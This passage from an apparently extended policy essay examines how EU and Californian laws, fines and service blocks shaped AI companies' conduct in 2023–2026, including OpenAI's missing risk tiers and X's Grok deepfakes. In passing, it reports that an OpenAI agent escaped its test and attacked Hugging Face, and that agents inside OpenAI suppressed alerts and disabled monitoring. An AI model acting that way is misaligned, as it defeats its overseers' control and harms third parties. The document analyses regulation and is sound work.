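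The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute. Once a developer sells a model in the EU, it must assess and reduce that model's risks, and officials can ask what the developer learned from an escape and what it changed before release. But this approach would miss models that developers keep for their own use, which include some of the most capable ones.

Until a court rules on the Commission's reading, the uncertainty weakens the threat of a fine. A developer that thinks a court is as likely to reject that reading as accept it will halve the fine it expects for poor containment. OpenAI may have a further defence, because its agent attacked Hugging Face before the Commission's power to fine began.

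### What SB 53 made OpenAI publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides a safety framework, it requires a transparency report before each new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the report must describe the model's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessment results. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This duty is the most relevant to the summer's incidents, which began inside the companies, but the public doesn't receive the summaries.

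In May, four months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for such laws. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that the company broke SB 53 at least three times.

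OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That answer is fairly convincing for cyberattacks. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking abilities and gave the model its highest risk rating, "critical", so the public lost little information because of the missing tier. The answer is much less convincing for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess that danger, according to the Midas Project. Loss of control is the same kind of failure that had just led to the attack on Hugging Face.

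California's fine gives OpenAI little reason to add the 12 missing tiers. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per model, or $12 million if it counted one per missing tier. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn $12 million in a little over five hours.

The four dangers closely match those the European Commission lists for the most advanced models, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework for the Commission as well as for California. Astra appeared a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, and OpenAI still published no tiers. This counts against the idea that a large fine quickly changes what a developer does before any fine is imposed, but the evidence is not conclusive because OpenAI may have given officials an unpublished assessment.

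### A break-in below the reporting threshold

California told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the act, loss of control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack apparently injured nobody and did far less damage than the act's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

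New York's 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either, since its law has a similar condition about injuries. OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. It had no duty to report the same event to another authority because of how legislators had defined an incident, and raising California's maximum fine would not have changed that.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the narrowing of the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after eight of California's members of Congress opposed it. A lower threshold would have given the state an official report, but would not by itself have stopped the agent from leaving its test.

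OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law too, saying in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says the company originally opposed the act. The incident may have changed its managers' minds. But California's attorney general announced an investigation the same month, so OpenAI also had reason to look cooperative and to help write rules that its competitors would have to follow.

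### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

Boone describes the case as resting on older and broader law than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this made the company a "public nuisance". He also alleges that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous.

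These remedies go well beyond SB 53's capped fines but may be harder to win. A prosecutor can easily show that a company failed to file a report, but Bonta must persuade a judge that OpenAI's precautions were so poor that its experiments endangered the public.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

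Anthropic's incident supports Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, which the court will have to consider.

Surrendering profits is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. If a company gains G from a dangerous practice and loses the same amount with probability p, it can still expect to keep

**(1 − p)G**

A developer that saves $50 million on containment and sees a one-in-four chance of having to give up those savings still expects to gain $37.5 million. Unless punishment is certain, deterring the company requires the threat of further losses, such as legal costs, lost customers or a court order that slows its research. The court order may matter most, because it could apply to every later model.

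### Facts that others can enforce

Supporters of disclosure duties can argue that the records these duties create matter more than the size of the statutory fine. SB 53 led OpenAI to write a framework that lists four dangers and a procedure for assessing them. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, could then compare that procedure with three releases and find what was missing, without access to the company's computers. Before the framework existed, the nonprofit could have said that OpenAI should assess loss of control, but not that OpenAI had promised to.

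Plaintiffs could also use such records in lawsuits. A company that publicly describes its safeguards risks a deception claim if it doesn't maintain them, and SB 53's cap doesn't apply to that claim. The losses beyond the fine, L in the compliance inequality, may then be far larger than F. OpenAI already faced suits from at least eight states over harm to chatbot users. After the attack on Hugging Face, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and the Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI calls the nonprofit's case completely without merit.

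The November suit only partly supports this argument. Bonta drew on OpenAI's own statements, including its October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. But Boone's account does not connect the deception claim to the framework SB 53 required. Bonta might have brought the same case using material OpenAI had published voluntarily, and OpenAI had been publishing safety documents for years before SB 53.

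Using a company's disclosures against it could also discourage disclosure. The Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the law would not have penalised OpenAI for keeping quiet about it. OpenAI announced the attack and published reports on it, and then faced a suit that quoted its findings. Other developers might respond by investigating or publishing less. According to Bot Mutiny, the EU's Scientific Panel was already worried in October that many incidents go unreported.

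A reduced fine for developers that report their own incidents would only partly solve this. California could offer the reduction only for incidents above SB 53's threshold, and it could not stop the European Commission or a private plaintiff from using what a developer reveals.

### Paperwork

A sceptic could read the same documents as evidence that companies write for regulators without changing how they make decisions. OpenAI treats one framework as the foundation of its safety work and another as a way to explain that work to authorities. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. If managers use only the older framework when they decide whether to release a model, the newer one written for regulators has no effect on the model.

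The thin training-data summaries, OpenAI's missing tiers and the timing of OpenAI's improvements all fit this account. Pusateri dated the improvements from the attack on Hugging Face, not from August 2025, when the European duties took effect, or the following January, when SB 53 did. That embarrassing accident seems to have improved OpenAI's containment more than a year of legal duties did.

Still, paperwork can affect safety indirectly. A company that must answer questions about model theft has to find out who can access the weights, and may discover a fault it hadn't looked for. The August requests covered security and outside evaluation, so engineers probably had to help write the answers. Whether they changed anything afterwards is unknown.

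The cost of each duty may explain much of the mixed record. Suppose that answering an information request costs the illustrative developer $2 million in staff time and legal fees. If the maximum European fine is $600 million, answering is worthwhile when not answering brings at least a one-in-300 chance of that fine. A month's delay to a major release might cost $300 million, which would be worthwhile only if it avoided a more than one-in-two chance of the same fine. California caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, so avoiding it would not justify spending $2 million to answer the request.

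The threat of a fine as large as the EU's can therefore plausibly get companies to answer questions, sign commitments and publish documents, but probably not to postpone an important model. The evidence that such threats change conduct is weakest for the changes that would most improve safety. California's fines are too small to explain even expensive paperwork, so companies must have published their documents there more out of habit, concern for their reputation or fear of other laws.

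### Evidence from the next cases

The training-data summaries offer the most direct test of whether the European fine works. Researchers could grade each company's summary as it stood on 1 August 2026 and again after the Commission's requests. If summaries improved whether or not the company received a request, the general threat of a fine would be the likely cause. If only the recipients' summaries improved, developers would seem to wait until officials ask. A change would be easier to detect in the summaries than in adherence to the Code of Practice, because poor summaries were common before August, while most companies had already signed the Code.

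OpenAI's next major release will be better evidence of whether the rules affect safety. If it comes with a tier for loss of control, and that tier leads OpenAI to add a safeguard or delay the release, a published duty will have changed the company's conduct. If the tier appears only after the release and changes nothing, the sceptics will have the better case. A change made after a court order would support neither side, because OpenAI would be complying with the order.

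Bonta's suit may produce evidence that researchers could not otherwise obtain. If the case gets far enough for OpenAI to hand over internal messages, they could show what managers knew before July about weaknesses in the test environment, what fixing them would have cost, and whether anyone mentioned SB 53 or the AI Act when deciding not to fix them. If lawyers discussed the framework's wording while engineers' requests for better isolation went unanswered, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI responded to the rules with paperwork. Messages showing that a manager approved spending on fixes because of a possible European fine would be evidence that the threat of penalties had worked, though not well enough to prevent the attack.

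## Whether blocking a service works faster than fining its owner

By December 2026, no one had been fined under the new European and Californian AI laws, but regulators had been using older privacy and online-safety laws against AI companies for almost four years. Some regulators ordered companies to stop serving users in their country, some fined them, and Italy did both to OpenAI. Companies responded faster to blocks than to fines, although several of their responses to blocks left much of the original problem in place.

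### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave out false personal information and had no age check, according to its later decision to fine the company (Garante, 2024). OpenAI itself blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order did not require internet providers to block the site.

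In its April 2023 notice *ChatGPT*, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a list of conditions. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the blocking order, and OpenAI said it had met the Garante's demands (Fortune, 2023). It had published more information about its use of personal data, created a way for people to have inaccurate information erased, and let users throughout Europe keep their conversations out of training. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) notes that OpenAI last revised its privacy notice the day before the Garante lifted the ban.

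The new age check was much weaker, because a child could get past it by lying. It only asked users to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were minors, that they had a parent's consent. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that after service resumed, the authority still wanted a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign.

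According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The decision was dated 2 November 2024, 19 months after the order, and announced that December. The authority also ordered a six-month information campaign. It had first asked for a campaign in April 2023, so it apparently found the campaign harder to obtain once ChatGPT was back online.

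A court in Rome suspended the data protection authority's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it, including both the fine and the campaign order, on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court found that the authority lacked jurisdiction, so it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). OpenAI had no European establishment in March 2023, but it opened one in Ireland before the authority fined it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a European base answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has that base.

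OpenAI probably moved so fast in 2023 because it worried that other countries would copy Italy. European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks of the order. OpenAI's Italian sales were too small to explain the speed. The company complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which puts that revenue at about €800,000.

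The threat of a fine may well explain why OpenAI blocked Italian users, since ignoring the order could have brought a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It explains less well why the company then changed ChatGPT to get them back, because staying out of Italy would also have obeyed the order.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The same authority had less success with two other chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days Luka removed erotic role-play for users around the world, but in March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Two years later the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that Replika's age checks were still inadequate, so its main complaint about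 children remained partly unresolved.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek did not negotiate and replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and on 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek only partly left the market and partly ignored the order, so many Italians could still reach its website. They could also use the model through other companies, because DeepSeek had published its weights.

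OpenAI had long-term plans to sell in Europe, so it had a reason to settle with regulators there. DeepSeek earned little in Europe and kept its servers in China. This fits the leverage explanation, since both companies faced the same authority and the same maximum fine.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53 percent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reports. The victims included children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

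Many governments reacted within the same two weeks. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking regulator responses to the Grok undressing controversy* covers regulators in ten countries and the European Commission. The table lists the main events alongside the changes X or xAI made.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure | Change by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 January | India gives X 72 hours to report on its response; Malaysia says it will summon X; Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X | None to image editing |
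| 9 January | US senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores | Only paying subscribers can use Grok's image tools on X |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does | None |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Grok on X stops editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
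| 26 January | European Commission opens an investigation | None |
| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation | None |
| June | WIRED reports that Grok's website still hosts sexual deepfakes | Some of the images become unavailable |
| October | Ofcom publishes a gap it found in X's age checks for pornography | X had closed the gap when Ofcom raised it |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | None yet |

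### What the order of events shows about cause

X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers a day before the first national block, so no block can have caused the change, although X may have feared one. The limit was a poor safeguard because anyone willing to pay could carry on. The British prime minister's office said it merely turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service" but also proved that X could act quickly, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

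The more substantial change of 14 January has too many possible causes to attribute it to any one of them. It came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Andrews, in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*, notes that it also came shortly after California began its own investigation. By then the images had been in the news for two weeks, and Elon Musk, who controls both companies, had first responded with jokes, as Lawfare recounts.

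X banned all users from editing photographs of real people in this way. If it had cared only about getting back into Indonesia and Malaysia, it could have restricted Grok there alone, so the wider ban suggests that X was also worried about larger markets such as Britain and the United States. But X may have chosen a single worldwide rule because it was easier to introduce in a hurry.

The dates in Britain also don't show whether X acted from fear of a block or fear of a fine, because every message from Ofcom carried both threats. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that in the most serious cases the regulator can ask a court to make internet providers block the site, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw their services.

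The blocks gave X something to gain by cooperating. Malaysia restored access to Grok later in January, and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after X promised safeguards. Investigators in London and Brussels could not offer similar relief because X had not yet lost anything there.

Apple and Google could have removed X's apps worldwide, which would have hurt X more than either Asian government did, but they kept the apps in their stores. Chinese app stores, by contrast, remove AI apps when officials tell them to.

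### How much safer Grok became

X's restrictions reduced the problem but did not end it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, WIRED reported that users had learned to evade the filters with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked.

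Part of the difficulty was that officials had pressed hardest on X, where the images were public. WIRED found its examples on Grok's separate website, but Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there or in Grok's separate app, because British law covers chatbots only in certain circumstances.

Fear of legal costs had not solved the problem either. SpaceX, now the parent company, told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok. That is almost four times what the European Commission had fined X the previous December. The potential cost may have encouraged further work on the filters, but WIRED found the images a few weeks after SpaceX disclosed the sum.

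A regulator sometimes needs neither a block nor a fine. In October, Ofcom told X that some accounts could, under specific conditions, see pornography without verifying their age, and X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom then paused that part of its case. This is how the enforcement pyramid should work, though the fault probably cost little to fix.

### Two years to fine X

The December 2025 fine concerned older complaints about X, not Grok. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million almost two years later. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and that X obstructed outside scrutiny of its advertisements and data. Pingen (2026) notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*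 that this was the first non-compliance decision under the act.

X paid the fine by March 2026 while challenging the decision in court (TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026)). It also promised, in an action plan, to improve its public archive of advertisements, give eligible researchers free access to public data and submit to an independent audit (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission accepted the plan in July after clarifying several points, although a board of national regulators had judged it insufficient. X has until January 2027 to carry it out, more than three years after the case began.

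These changes could be more useful than Grok's hurried filters, because researchers with data could find problems that X has not noticed or admitted. But X will have much less reason to keep the archive and the data access it promised if the court annuls the decision. In September the US Justice Department asked to support X's challenge, and one of its officials accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

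The Commission had still not decided its Grok case in early December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. Vergnolle argues that if officials cannot enforce the act against child sexual abuse images, which hardly anyone doubts are illegal, they will struggle with more contested harms.

### Temporary orders and final decisions

The Italian and European cases make blocking look faster, compared with fining, than it is. Italy's authority could provisionally restrict ChatGPT before proving anything, but had to finish an investigation before imposing a fine. That difference in procedure accounts for much of the 19-month gap.

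Blocking can also be slow under British law. Ofcom must go to court to block a site, and it can usually apply only while the site is still breaking the rules. Ofcom's online safety director explains in a letter to Parliament that even a temporary order requires about as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). He suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent changes itself. Ofcom also said in February that it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely because they affect free expression.

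Governments got the fastest results where one official or ministry could act alone. This was the case in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia, and in the United States, where the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Letting one official or ministry act alone also makes a mistaken or politically motivated order more likely.

### Fines that nobody can collect

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, including pictures of Europeans. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had paid none of this total of about €96 million by October 2025, when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

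Clearview had no European office, customers or bank account that a regulator could reach. Its fines were large, but the expected penalty was small because the chance it would have to pay was close to zero. Blocking its service would also have failed, since Clearview was not selling to Europeans and could copy their photographs from abroad.

In the United States, by contrast, Clearview AI agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies, and later gave people who had sued over their photographs a claim to 23 percent of the company's value. American courts could reach both its assets and its customers.

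Clearview is an extreme case, but companies often leave fines unpaid. By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 companies under the Online Safety Act. According to Griffiths, only two had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2 percent of the total. Most of the 11 were small foreign firms, and he expects larger firms with British assets to pay more often. Ofcom cannot seek a block just because a company ignores its fine, and Griffiths asks Parliament to consider changing that. If Parliament made that change, blocks would serve mainly to make fines credible.

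### Objections to blocking

Blocking a service harms users who have done nothing wrong. Italians who used ChatGPT for work or study lost it for a month because of OpenAI's failings. Officials can limit this harm by targeting only the dangerous feature. Indonesia blocked Grok without blocking X, and an order against image editing alone would have been narrower still. This isn't possible when the fault affects the whole product, as with Italy's objection to how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

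Users can also get around a block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italians turned to tools for bypassing internet restrictions after ChatGPT became unavailable. Italian programmers' coding output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Evasion on that scale makes a block less effective at protecting users, but it reduces the state's leverage less, because a company that wants business customers and a place in the app stores cannot rely on people who hide their location. OpenAI met most of the authority's demands even though Italians could still reach ChatGPT with these tools.

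Blocks seem to suit faults that officials can see. Anyone could check whether ChatGPT had a new privacy notice or whether Grok would undress people in photographs, so officials knew what to demand and when to lift the block. Poor risk management is much harder to detect. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A slow investigation in which the company must answer questions is more likely to uncover such failings than a block imposed over a weekend.

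Advocates of blocking can reply that officials could refuse to restore a service until an outside auditor had examined it. That would have been reasonable for Grok, but it would do little about a frontier developer that protects its model weights poorly, because officials might learn of the weakness only after a thief had copied the weights.

The last objection is that a block puts little pressure on a company that can do without the market, as DeepSeek illustrates. A small country faces this problem with almost any large developer, unless other countries are likely to follow. The company's departure may still protect residents if the danger comes from using the service, but not if the company can harm them from abroad, as Clearview did, or has already published a dangerous model for anyone to download.

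### Records that would date the decisions

Virginia and Oregon accuse Musk's companies of avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). If the companies have to hand over documents in these suits, messages from January could show when managers ordered the restriction of 14 January and which government they were discussing. An order before 10 January would rule out the Asian blocks as the cause, while an order on the 11th in a message about Indonesia would be strong evidence that the blocks led to the restriction.

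X's audit under its action plan will test the fine's effect. Researchers could request the same data and search for the same advertisements before and after January 2027. If access improves and stays better after the court rules, even if X wins, the slow European case will have had a more lasting effect than the January filters. The fine will have produced only temporary compliance if X withdraws access as soon as the legal threat disappears.

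The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect at the start of December 2026, allows a more direct comparison. Researchers could send the same test requests to Grok and to smaller "nudification" services every week from several European countries. If some national authorities block the services while others only open cases that could end in fines, the tests would show where the tools stopped working first and whether they were working again a few months later. The tests would need to include services with no European assets, because the effects of blocking and fines should differ most for those companies.
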